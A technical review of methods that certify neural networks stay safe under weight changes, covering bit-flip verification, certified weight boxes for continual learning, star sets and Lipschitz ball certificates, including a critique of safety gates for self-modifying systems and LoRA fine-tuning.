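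This comparison included networks with up to 6.06 million parameters, but it checked only a sample of up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. For the largest network, that is about 1,110 parameters, or 0.02%. The comparison measures how fast the method runs on networks of that size, but it doesn't verify the parameters outside the sample.

The full two-stage check covered every parameter of smaller ReLU networks, with an hour for each task. All the properties held before any bits changed. The table gives the results for three groups:

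- digit classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, 8-bit weights, one changed bit and a fixed image;
- aircraft networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 8-bit weights and up to one, two or four changed bits;
- digit classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 100 neurons, 4-bit or 8-bit weights, the same bit limits, and pixel changes of up to zero, two or four grey levels.

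| Networks | Tasks | Proved by SymPoly | Proved by Gurobi | Broken by a bit change | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers | 120 | 47 | 4 | 69 | 0 |
| Aircraft | 165 | 11 | 3 | 133 | 18 |
| Larger digit classifiers | 720 | 592 | 20 | 20 | 88 |

The two stages work well together on the small classifiers. SymPoly failed to prove the property in 73 tasks, and the property was false in 69 of them. On average, Gurobi took less than a second per task, while SymPoly took 30 to 352 seconds. All 2,160 tasks on small classifiers, including those with 4-bit weights, more changed bits and varying pixels, reached a definite answer. In the group shown here, more than half of the answers were counterexamples, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as verifying the absence of successful bit changes.

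In the aircraft networks, SymPoly cleared between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters, depending on the property. Yet 133 of the 165 tasks ended with a counterexample, because a single vulnerable parameter is enough to break a property. If 0.2% of the roughly 13,300 parameters in such a network are unresolved, that leaves about 27 to examine. (Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions of the aircraft networks, since DeepPoly could prove few of the properties on the originals.)

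For the larger classifiers, SymPoly alone settled 82% of the tasks, taking 12 minutes on average with a fixed image and about 34 minutes with varying pixels. All 88 timeouts came from the 240 tasks with pixel changes of up to four grey levels. When Zhang and colleagues extended the limit to four hours, Gurobi settled some of the timed-out tasks, finding more often proofs than counterexamples.

Even if the verification is unfinished, every parameter that SymPoly clears is safe against the permitted changes. Engineers then need integrity checks only for the few that remain.

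### Bit changes and fine-tuning

SymPoly's bounds hold for every real number in an interval, including those that no bit change can produce. If BFAVerifier proves the property for a weight stored as 85 over the interval from 21 to 117, the property also holds after any fine-tuning that changes only that weight and keeps it in this range. An engineer could therefore base the interval on the expected size of the update instead of on possible bit changes.

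The number of changed bits is a poor measure of an update's size. The stored value −1 is 11111111, and increasing it by one to 0 changes all eight bits. Changing up to four bits of −1 gives values in the intervals from −121 to −1 and from 15 to 127. A proof for both intervals therefore covers a change from −1 to −121 but not from −1 to 0.

The larger obstacle is that fine-tuning changes nearly every weight at once. Proving that each weight can change safely on its own does not prove that they can all change together. In the two-weight network from earlier, with output v·w·x and a limit of 1.5, raising either weight alone from 1 to 1.4 is safe because the output reaches only 1.4. If both weights rise to 1.4, the output reaches 1.96, which exceeds the limit.

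Flipping a bit can change a weight by more than the largest weight in its layer. A gradient step usually changes each weight very little, but these small changes can add up. If a neuron receives 100 inputs of up to 1, changing each of its weights by 0.01 can change its weighted sum by 1, as much as changing a single weight by 1. Fine-tuning can change the weighted sum of every neuron in every layer this way.

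SymPoly can treat several parameters as unknown at once, though Zhang and colleagues tested it with only one. The network with 129,900 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs. At about 60 pairs a second, roughly the rate for single parameters in the slower experiments, checking them all for one task would take over four years. Zhang and colleagues leave grouping these combinations to future work. Fine-tuning needs an analysis that lets all the weights vary together, as the parameter boxes that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for training do.

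## Boxes of safe weights: Provably Safe Model Updates

BFAVerifier checks a set of changes fixed in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead start from a requirement on the network and search for a large set of weights that meets it, with every weight free to vary at the same time.

### Locally invariant domains

Let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for the network with parameters θ on an input x whose correct answer is y, with lower scores being better. In the experiments, φ measures error, so its average is one minus the accuracy. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current parameters and satisfies

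for all θ' in T, the average of φ(θ', x, y) over the task's data distribution is at most δ.

"Connected" means the region is in one piece. With δ = 0.1, every network in T is at least 90% accurate on the task. A region containing only the current network qualifies if that network is accurate enough, but it allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore want the largest region that qualifies.

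Finding the largest safe region is intractable. The region can have any shape, so it may have no short description, and checking a candidate means finding the worst network inside it. Combining regions is also hard. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, cite a proof that finding the overlap of two regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard. They use boxes instead, as do Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. Describing a box for a network with p parameters takes only 2p numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and any overlap between two boxes is also a box.

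A box usually leaves out some safe networks. In the earlier two-weight network, the output stays within its limit of 1.5 as long as w·v ≤ 1.5. If neither weight may fall below 0.8, the safe region is the area under the curve w·v = 1.5, and the largest box inside it lets both weights rise to √1.5, or about 1.22. This box covers about 43% of the safe area. Another box lets w rise to 1.5 but holds v at or below 1. Its area is 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the largest box, but it is more useful if the next task needs w = 1.4.

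### Interval bounds with unknown weights

To check a box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation (IBP) with a midpoint and a radius for every weight as well as for every neuron. If a layer's weights have midpoints W_μ and radii W_r, and the values entering it have midpoints h_μ and radii h_r, the layer's sums have

midpoint W_μ·h_μ and radius |W_μ|·h_r + W_r·|h_μ| + W_r·h_r.

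Each bias adds its midpoint and radius, and a ReLU acts on the two limits separately. The formula contains four matrix products where an ordinary layer has one, so the calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network once.

For the two-weight network with x = 1 and both weights between 0.8 and 1.2, the hidden neuron has midpoint 1 and radius 0.2. Multiplying by v gives midpoint 1 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.44, so the output lies between 0.56 and 1.44. The upper limit is exact, but the true minimum is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The midpoint formula is slightly less precise but faster than the multiplication Wołczyk and colleagues define, which compares the four products of the endpoints and gives 0.64.

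In a classifier, the last layer produces a range for each class's score. The worst case for an example combines the lowest score for the correct class with the highest scores for all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, every network in the box labels that example correctly. The share of examples in a dataset that pass this test is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box on that dataset.

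### Where the bounds lose precision

IBP treats repeated occurrences of the same unknown as independent, whether it is a weight or an input. With x = 1 and w between 0.8 and 1.2, it gives ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(w·x) a range from 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, although the true value is always 0.

A fully connected network uses each weight only once per input, but an early weight can affect the output along many paths. Suppose the neuron ReLU(w·x) feeds 100 neurons in the next layer, each of which passes the value on unchanged, and the output adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. Changing w does not change the output, but IBP returns a range from −20 to 20.

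For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the search to leave wide ranges in the last layers and narrow ones in the early layers. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be practically frozen. The certificate is still valid, but the box may leave too little room to learn anything that requires new features in those layers.

The method also loses precision when the requirement is an average over many examples, because it finds the worst weights for each example separately. Consider a classifier with a single unknown bias b between −0.2 and 0.2. One example has the score 0.1 + b, which should be positive, and another has −0.1 + b, which should be negative. At b = −0.2 only the first example is wrong, and at b = 0.2 only the second is. Every network in the range gets at least one example right, so the lowest accuracy is 50%. But each example is wrong for some value of b,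 so the method certifies only 0% accuracy.

Better bounds on single examples would not fix this, because all the examples share the same weights.

IBP is exact for each example if only the last linear layer can change, as in most of the larger experiments below. The layer's inputs are then constant, and each class's score has its own weights, so a single network in the box can produce the worst value of every score at once. The only imprecision comes from averaging over examples.

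### Searching for a large box

The search has to balance the size of the box against the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the two in a *Lagrangian*,

L = size of the box + λ·(δ − average worst-case score),

where λ is a penalty weight that is never negative. The search alternates between two kinds of gradient step, adjusting the limits of the box to raise L and adjusting λ to lower it. If the average worst-case score is above δ, the bracket is negative, so λ grows and the next steps shrink the box. If the score is below δ, λ falls and the box can expand. (The update rules printed in the paper have both signs reversed. This is probably a slip, since the rules are right for a program that minimises −L.)

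In the two-weight example, both weights can vary by up to r around 1, and r is the measure of size. The Lagrangian is r + λ·(1.5 − (1 + r)²). Its balance point is at r ≈ 0.22 and λ ≈ 0.41, where the highest output is exactly 1.5.

The search uses *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Gradient steps require a score that changes smoothly, and true accuracy jumps whenever a predicted label changes. Because the search can stop at a box that slightly violates the requirement, only a final calculation that bounds the true accuracy over the finished box counts as the certificate.

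In one run of the search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes in which the network learned its second task best had appeared early on. The later steps enlarged the box by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that affect it most stayed nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop the search early and save boxes along the way. For the handwritten-digit experiments, they ran 200 steps, saved a box every 20, and certified each saved box.

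A box is easy to enforce because the training program only has to set any weight that passes a limit back to that limit. In the box with both upper limits at 1.22, a proposed update to w = 1.4 and v = 1.1 becomes w = 1.22 and v = 1.1. With several saved boxes, the program can use the one nearest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data. The certificate holds regardless of which data or training algorithm produced the update, so nobody has to work out where each training step could lead.

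When a second task arrives, the program trains inside the first box, computes a new box for the second task and keeps the overlap. The current network lies in both boxes, so the overlap is never empty, but it can only shrink with each task. If the engineer has kept examples from the old tasks, the program can instead compute a fresh box around the current weights, and this box may extend beyond the old one.

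### What the certificate covers

A certificate of 90% accuracy allows each network in the box to be wrong on any tenth of the data. For a collision-avoidance network, the errors could include all the most dangerous encounters. IBP can take a range of inputs as well as a range of weights, so an engineer could instead require correct behaviour on every input in a region, but the bounds would be wider and the box smaller.

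The certificate also has to extend from a finite sample to the whole data distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. To conclude with confidence 1 − β that the true average is at most δ, the measured average must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of examples. At 99% confidence the correction is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 4.8 points for 1,000. A single application covers every network in the box, provided each example's score is its worst case over the box and nobody used these examples to choose the box.

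That last condition is easy to break. The text calls for held-out data, but the printed algorithm uses the same dataset for training and the box search. Certifying ten saved boxes on the same 1,000 examples also raises the required correction from 4.8 to 5.9 points if all ten certificates are to hold at once. The method with stored examples recomputes the box from 200 examples per old task, and a certificate based on only 200 examples would need a correction of nearly 11 points. The tables of experimental settings list no value for β, so it is unclear whether the plotted certificates include any correction.

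### InterContiNet

Wołczyk and colleagues had already trained networks inside certified boxes in 2022, with a method called InterContiNet that trains on each task in two phases. The first phase adjusts the midpoints of the weight ranges in the ordinary way, keeping them inside the previous task's box. The second fixes the midpoints, starts from the widest ranges that fit inside that box, and shrinks them until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

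In one test on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set to 95%, no later training inside the box could reduce that accuracy below about 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, the guarantee was nearly worthless. Measured accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90% through all the later tasks, because the network that training finds can be far better than the worst one in the box.

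These guarantees cover only the training examples. Wołczyk and colleagues also had to leave out batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values using running averages of the data, because future data can change the averages. (Their main theorem has one inequality backwards. It states that the worst loss over a later, smaller box is at least as high as over the earlier box that contains it. The guarantee needs only the opposite, which is true.)

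Most of the paper's comparisons use standard tests of *continual learning*, in which a network learns several tasks in a row. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, one per task. In the task-incremental version, the network receives the pair's identity and only has to tell its two digits apart. In the domain-incremental version, it sorts digits from any pair into the same two groups, without receiving the pair's identity. In the class-incremental version, it must choose among all ten digits. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks at the end of training.

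| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF (learning without forgetting) trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, but neither gives a guarantee. On these small networks, the hard limits did not reduce InterContiNet's accuracy much compared with the alternatives. The gap was larger on colour photographs. In the task-incremental version of Split-CIFAR10, a similar test with ten classes of photographs, InterContiNet reached 72.6% accuracy and LwF reached 93.0%.

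### The experiments with larger boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran Split-MNIST 100 times, using random pairs of one odd and one even digit and a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. They report that their method's average accuracy was comparable to EWC's and LwF's in the two harder versions, domain-incremental and class-incremental, and that it retained the first task better in the domain-incremental version. With 15,000 stored examples, their method also beat A-GEM, which uses stored examples to correct the training steps, in the class-incremental version.

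InterContiNet's boxes often shrank to almost nothing in these runs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, citing learning rates from 10³ to 10⁻²⁰ in the InterContiNet paper's appendix. Wołczyk and colleagues, however, found that InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a sequence of 20 photograph tasks. The two teams used different networks, and a method often does worse when a competing team tunes it.

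The new method is faster than InterContiNet. For two Split-MNIST tasks, it took 43 seconds on average over 50 runs, including 13 for the box search. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for its box, and ordinary training took 16. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to the box search, but the search accounts for 13 of the 27 seconds added to ordinary training. The rest presumably comes from keeping the weights inside the box during training.

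A bigger problem is that the box limits how much the network can learn. In a two-task version of the class-incremental test with a plain box, the first task stayed safe, but accuracy on the second averaged only 20%. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task, so that the search could give the others wider ranges, raised second-task accuracy to 39%.

The best results came from using a small sample of the second task to identify the weights that task would need, then freezing the other 82.5% during the search. Second-task accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over 15 runs. An engineer who knows roughly what the next update is for can therefore get a much more useful box, though this gives up some of the appeal of a certificate that works for any future data.

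The Split-CIFAR10 experiments started from ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. In the main text, the ten classes are divided at random into five tasks, and the whole network is trained on the first task but only its final linear layer on later ones. The appendix instead describes a small classifier on top of ResNet18's features and lists four hand-picked pairs of classes, such as cat and truck. In both accounts, the layers that extract image features stay fixed after the first task. Accuracy over 15 runs was again comparable to the alternatives, and better in the domain-incremental version, although the certified minimum there was lower than the accuracy the other methods reached.

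The tests on language models follow the same plan. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. They trained a linear layer on these to detect hateful comments in one dataset, computed a box for the layer, and updated the layer on five other datasets. They did the same for sentiment analysis, starting with English reviews and then updating on other languages. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original data, and the updated classifiers often came close to a baseline trained with EWC.

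That comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline for hateful comments used the embeddings of a single model, M2-BERT. A classifier built on a different model may match the baseline only because that model's embeddings are better. The certificates here also concern *macro accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class, so Hoeffding's inequality would have to be applied to each class separately, with a larger correction for the rarer class.

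The language models never change in these tests, although the paper presents the tests as fine-tuning of foundation models. The box covers one linear layer, where IBP is exact for each example. We can't tell from these results how large a box would be if the weights inside the language model could change too.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A box lets all the weights reach their limits at once, so a box that is safe throughout has to leave out some safe combinations. In the two-weight network, suppose w = 1 + a and v = 1 − a. The highest output is 1 − a², which is never above 1, so a could safely range from −0.5 to 0.5. But any box containing both ends of that line also contains w = v = 1.5, where the output is 2.25. A *zonotope* can follow the line because it consists of a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a number in a limited range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues name zonotopes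 as a possible shape for the safe region but report results only for boxes.

More precise shapes can also help in tracking the values of the neurons, even when the weights vary in a box. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, do this with *star sets*. A star set contains all the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c and the v's are fixed lists of numbers and the α's are unknowns that must satisfy a list of linear constraints. In ModelStar, the α's stand for changes to the weights. In the example where IBP gave −0.4 to 0.4, w is 1 + α with α between −0.2 and 0.2. Both terms become 1 + α, and their difference is 0, because the star set records that they share the same α.

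If only one layer's weights change and the input is fixed, the star set describes that layer's sums exactly. It stays exact through later linear layers, which only multiply c and the v's by constants. A ReLU that could be on or off forces an approximation. Changes in a second layer do too, because the unknown weights there multiply values that already contain unknowns.

A fully connected layer between two rows of 256 neurons has 65,536 weights, and therefore 65,536 unknown α's. Zubair and colleagues prove that one unknown per neuron is enough if each weight change affects only one neuron, as it does in such a layer when the weights vary independently. This reduces the number of unknowns to 256 without any loss. In a convolutional layer, one weight affects many neurons, so using one unknown per neuron makes the set larger than it should be.

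*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests ModelStar on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. Each weight in the fourth layer may move by up to 0.2% of the range of weights in that layer, which is about the error from rounding to eight bits. ModelStar proves that the label stays correct for 69 of 100 test images and leaves the other 31 undecided, while an earlier method based on linear bounds proves it for 13. Every network in this box of weights is therefore at least 69% accurate on these 100 images.

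The extra precision of star sets takes more computation. IBP needs a few matrix products per layer, whereas a star set needs linear programs to find each neuron's limits before a ReLU. More neurons require more linear programs, and more unknowns make each program larger. Tumlin and colleagues tested changes to one layer at a time and report that the method is slow when layers are wide or several layers change. NNV3 also cannot yet handle attention layers, which language models depend on.

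*Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* (Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, 2023) lets the weights in all layers vary by replacing the fixed numbers in c and the v's with intervals. On three of the aircraft networks, with every weight and bias allowed to move by 0.00001, the method took 36, 114 and 92 seconds, against 321, 584 and 595 for the mixed-integer encoding of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal. But the intervals don't record which values share a weight, so for a fixed input the method would again return −0.4 to 0.4 for the difference that is always 0. It also splits on every ReLU that could be on or off, so in the worst case a network with N neurons needs 2^N linear programs. The tables give running times but not the width of the output ranges, so they don't show how much precision the method gives up for its speed.

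IBP is more practical for a search that recalculates its bounds hundreds of times. The final certificate needs only one calculation per example, so an engineer could search with IBP and then certify the finished box with star sets. If the box covers one layer of moderate width, this could prove a higher minimum accuracy without changing the box.

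## Balls of safe parameters from Lipschitz bounds

A ball certificate is a single number r such that every update shorter than r is safe, whereas a box certificate needs two limits for every weight. The length of an update u, written |u|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A program can check a proposed update without a solver by computing |u| and comparing it with r, but finding r is harder.

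### The radius m/L

Suppose the score f must not exceed c for any input in X, and its present maximum is c − m, so the margin is m. Suppose also that L is a parameter-space Lipschitz bound that holds throughout the ball of radius r = m/L around θ. Then for any update u shorter than r,

f(x; θ + u) ≤ f(x; θ) + L·|u| < (c − m) + L·(m/L) = c.

The argument is partly circular, because r depends on L, which must hold on the whole ball of radius r. For example, the two-weight network has a margin of 0.5 at w = v = 1, where the gradient of its highest output, w·v, has length √2. Using L = √2 would give r = 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. But w = v = 1.24 is inside that ball, about 0.339 from the starting point, and its highest output is about 1.54, which is over the limit of 1.5.

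Within a distance r of the starting point, the gradient's norm can be as large as √2 + r. Solving r(√2 + r) = 0.5 therefore gives a valid radius, r ≈ 0.293. The nearest unsafe networks lie just beyond w = v = √1.5, about 0.318 from the starting point, so the certified radius is most of the true safe radius. Choosing too large a region for L makes the certified radius smaller. If L has to hold on a ball of radius 1, it rises to 2.414 and the certified radius falls to 0.207.

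The remaining gap exists because the calculation uses the steepest slope in the ball for the whole distance. At distance s from the start, the slope is at most √2 + s. Integrating this bound along the path gives a change of at most √2·r + r²/2, and setting this equal to 0.5 gives the exact answer, r = √3 − √2 ≈ 0.318. For a large network, though, finding even one valid L is hard.

The ball's radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole update, so small changes to many weights can add up to an update that falls outside it. With a radius of 0.293, one weight can move by 0.293 if the others stay fixed, but if 10,000 weights all move equally, each can move by only 0.0029.

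### Bounds from layer norms

The *spectral norm* of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Neyshabur and colleagues used these norms in 2017 to bound the effect of a weight change, while studying why trained networks do well on new data. Their bound covers ReLU networks with d layers, no biases, and inputs no longer than B. Suppose an update adds a matrix Uᵢ to each layer's weights Wᵢ, and ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d in every layer. Then the output changes by at most

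e·B·(‖W₁‖·…·‖W_d‖)·(‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e ≈ 2.718. A change in one layer reaches the output through the later layers, each of which can lengthen it by at most its norm. ReLUs never lengthen a difference. The update also changes the later layers, but it increases each norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d, and d such factors multiply to less than e.

In the two-weight network, both norms are 1 and B is 1, so the output changes by at most e times the sum of the two weight changes. For an update of length r, that sum is at most √2·r, which gives a certified radius of 0.130. This radius is valid but less than half the true value.

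Deeper networks have much smaller certified radii. With ten layers of norm 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.058. If every layer has norm 2, the bound grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512 and the radius shrinks to about 0.0001.

The product of norms is a tight bound only if every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave a non-negative input unchanged, but their norms multiply to 4. Five such pairs still leave the input unchanged, but the product grows to 1,024.

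Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm avoids this waste, but it is valid only for linear networks. If one layer turns z into (z, −z) and the next adds the two values, the matrices multiply to zero, but with a ReLU between them the output is |z|.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

Weng and colleagues (2020) computed regions of parameter space in which a network's prediction cannot change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, instead ask how small a weight change can be and still produce a given new output. They name Weng's work as the closest precedent for their Lipschitz result.

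For one input and one layer, the smallest weight change that produces the required change in the layer's sums has length |t|/|z|, where z is the list of values the layer receives and t is the list of amounts by which its sums must change. In the two-weight network, the second layer receives 1 and must raise its output by 0.5, so v must change by 0.5 if it changes alone. If both weights can change, a total change of length 0.318 is enough. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes in more layers never increases the smallest total change, but they have no closed formula for several layers.

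They tested the formula on a five-layer classifier with two inputs. The computed minimum ranged from 0.104 in the fourth layer to 0.421 in the first. When they trained one layer at a time to change the label, every successful change was longer than the computed minimum for its layer. The closest was a change of length 0.110 in the fourth layer, where the minimum was 0.104.

This minimum is still not a safe radius, because it applies to one chosen set of output scores, and another set that also gives the wrong label might need a smaller weight change. The formula also requires the later layers to be invertible near the current values, which is often not the case with ReLUs.

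Their second result is a ball certificate for classifiers. If γ is the correct class's lead over the next class, and L bounds the change in the whole list of scores, no update shorter than

γ/(√2·L)

can change the label. The √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. The theorem assumes that the network has such an L, but with two or more layers no single L holds for all parameters, because the slope grows with the weights. The engineer again has to fix a region first.

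Evans and Tanner applied the certificate to pruning in the image classifier ResNet18. For one image the lead was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved the parameters by 0.0020, inside the ball. The label first changed at 17%, after a move of 0.0914, which is 29 times the radius. (The entry for 11% gives a move of 0.0168, larger than the 0.0135 listed for 12%. It is probably a misprint for 0.0068, which matches the bound printed beside it.)

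They describe the result as a provable threshold under their assumptions. But their L is a numerical estimate of the steepest slope at the current weights, like √2 in the two-weight example. It doesn't bound the slope elsewhere in the ball, so the threshold is an estimate too.

### A ball as a gate for updates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes using the ball to decide which updates to accept in systems that repeatedly modify their own parameters. Scrivens argues that a learned classifier does this poorly when safe and unsafe updates look alike, because pushing its rate of accepting unsafe updates towards zero also makes it reject nearly all the safe ones. A valid ball still accepts some updates, and never accepts an unsafe one.

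The main test system is a small recurrent network that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. The margin m is the robot's shortest distance from any obstacle, over a fixed list of start and target positions. L bounds how far the robot's path can shift per unit of parameter change. An update shorter than m/L shifts the path by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. This proof is correct if L is valid, but it covers only the listed start and target positions.

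A second preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), contains most of the experiments. In the experiment with 240 parameters, the margin was 0.326. Scrivens estimated L from 300 trial changes to the parameters, 250 in random directions and 50 to single parameters. The largest observed slope was about 17.8, and multiplying it by a safety factor of 2.5 gave L = 44.57 and therefore a radius of 0.0073. All 200 random updates drawn from the ball were safe. The gate then accepted all 500 proposed updates, none of them unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

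These updates were very small. The classifiers in the same preprint were given random changes of about 0.01 per parameter, and Scrivens calculates that fewer than one in a million updates of that size would fall inside the ball.

### Why sampling is not enough

The largest slope in a sample may be well below the true maximum. Suppose the robot's path responded to parameter changes in only one direction, a mixture of all 240 parameters. A random change would typically have only about a fifteenth of its length in that direction, and the largest slope from 250 random changes would be about a fifth of the true L. Multiplying that slope by 2.5 would still give only half of L, so the ball would be twice as wide as it should be.

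Testing 200 random points would not reveal the mistake, because fewer than one in a trillion points in this example's oversized ball are unsafe. Whatever the geometry, 200 safe results only show, with 95% confidence, that less than 1.5% of the random updates in the ball are unsafe. Training updates also aren't random, since they follow the directions that change the network's behaviour most. Scrivens lists the lack of any test against adversarial updates as a limitation.

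The ball failed in an experiment with a simulated two-joint arm that had to avoid obstacle zones. One of five runs accepted 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks, which a valid L would have made impossible.

### The analytical bounds

For networks with 84 to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also computes L analytically and calls the resulting guarantee unconditional. The sampled values below already include the safety factor of 2.5.

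| Parameters | Margin | Sampled L | Analytical L | Radius from sampled L | Radius from analytical L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The sampled L hardly changes with network size, while the analytical L grows 122-fold. If an update spreads evenly over all 17,408 parameters, a radius of 0.00003 lets each move by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding one weight of about 0.7 to 16-bit half precision can move it by 0.00024, which is eight times the radius.

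For the sampled radii, Scrivens reports that the usable change per parameter falls roughly as d^(−0.54), where d is the number of parameters. The same fit to the analytical radii gives about d^(−1.5), so with ten times as many parameters, the usable change per parameter is about 30 times smaller.

The appendix gives two ways to compute an analytical L, and neither comes with a complete proof. One uses Gronwall's inequality, a standard limit on how quickly two solutions of a differential equation can drift apart. It bounds the change in the controller's output by

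‖W_out‖·exp(‖W_rec‖·T)·T·|u|,

where W_out contains the output weights, W_rec the recurrent weights, and T is the length of the run. As printed, this is false. If W_out is zero, the bound is zero, yet changing W_out clearly changes the output. The formula also concerns the steering signal, whereas safety depends on the robot's position. It has no term for the robot's physics, or for the way a changed path alters the controller's later inputs.

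The analytical values in the table come from the other method, which solves an equation for how strongly each parameter affects the path. Solving this equation along the present path gives the slope at the present parameters. The appendix does not extend this slope to the rest of the ball, so the guarantee has the same gap as using √2 for the two-weight network. The results also raise doubt because the analytical L is 45.7 for each of four feedforward controllers, which have from 130 to 4,610 parameters, although L should depend on each network's weights.

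The analytical balls are far smaller than the sampled ones and may well be safe. But the printed argument doesn't prove that they are, so "unconditional" is too strong.

### Chaining balls together

A single ball limits how far a network can ever move, so Scrivens uses *chaining*. The program makes updates inside the current ball and picks the best resulting network. It then runs the full safety check on that network, measures a new margin and a new L, and draws a new ball around it.

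In the two-weight example, the first ball has a radius of 0.293. The point w = 1.2, v = 0.8 is inside it, and moving there lowers the highest output to 0.96, which gives a margin of 0.54 and a new radius of about 0.308. Further steps could reach w = 2, v = 0.5, far outside the first ball. If the first step goes to w = v = 1.2 instead, the margin is only 0.06 and the new radius is 0.035, so the steps get smaller as the output approaches the limit.

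Each ball in the chain needs its own valid margin and L, so chaining reduces the number of full checks but doesn't make any of them easier. If L is too small for a ball, the guarantee for that ball fails.

The results of the robot experiment resembled the second path in the example. Over ten balls, performance improved by about 10%, while the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007. On the two-joint arm without obstacles, a controller counted as safe if its average reward stayed above −20. Training raised the reward, so the margin grew too, from 2.88 to 5.61, and Scrivens remarks that improvement made the system safer. With obstacles, the margin in one typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001.

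### Language models

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of the original weight matrices. This left about 1.26 million parameters to train. The safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts.

Scrivens estimated a Lipschitz constant for each of the 28 layers from small trial changes, with a safety factor of 5. The constants summed to 90.59, so a margin of 1.0 gave a radius of 0.011. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 triggered the prompt check, passed it, and started a new ball. The parameters ended up 2.58 from where they began, or 234 times the radius.

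Scrivens states that the guarantee depends on the estimated constants, and that ten prompts test the mechanism rather than the model's safety in use. The margin is a further problem because it appears to be the share of prompts the model passes; a repeat of the experiment with 50 prompts ended at 0.98, or 49 out of 50. This share jumps when the model's answer to one prompt changes from safe to unsafe, and no finite L is valid near such a jump.

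The margin also looks too large. The repeat counted 0.98 as unsafe, so even a model that passes every prompt is at most 0.02 from failing. With L = 90.59, the radius would be about 0.0002 instead of 0.011.

In the repeat, 151 steps stayed inside the ball, and the prompt check rejected 20 of the other 49. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates, 79% and 75.5%, as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check. The similarity could equally mean that the ball's size has little to do with safety. The final model failed the check, which should not happen if the gate works. Either an unsafe model was inside the ball, or training continued from a model that the prompt check had rejected.

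An earlier test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, used a smoother safety score. Scrivens counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its fine-tuned value. The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, which gives a radius m/L of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the vector of trainable parameters. All 50 random updates inside this ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. At least one of those eight was probably shorter than 97, since that is about 19 times the length of the parameter vector. If so, the estimated L was too low.

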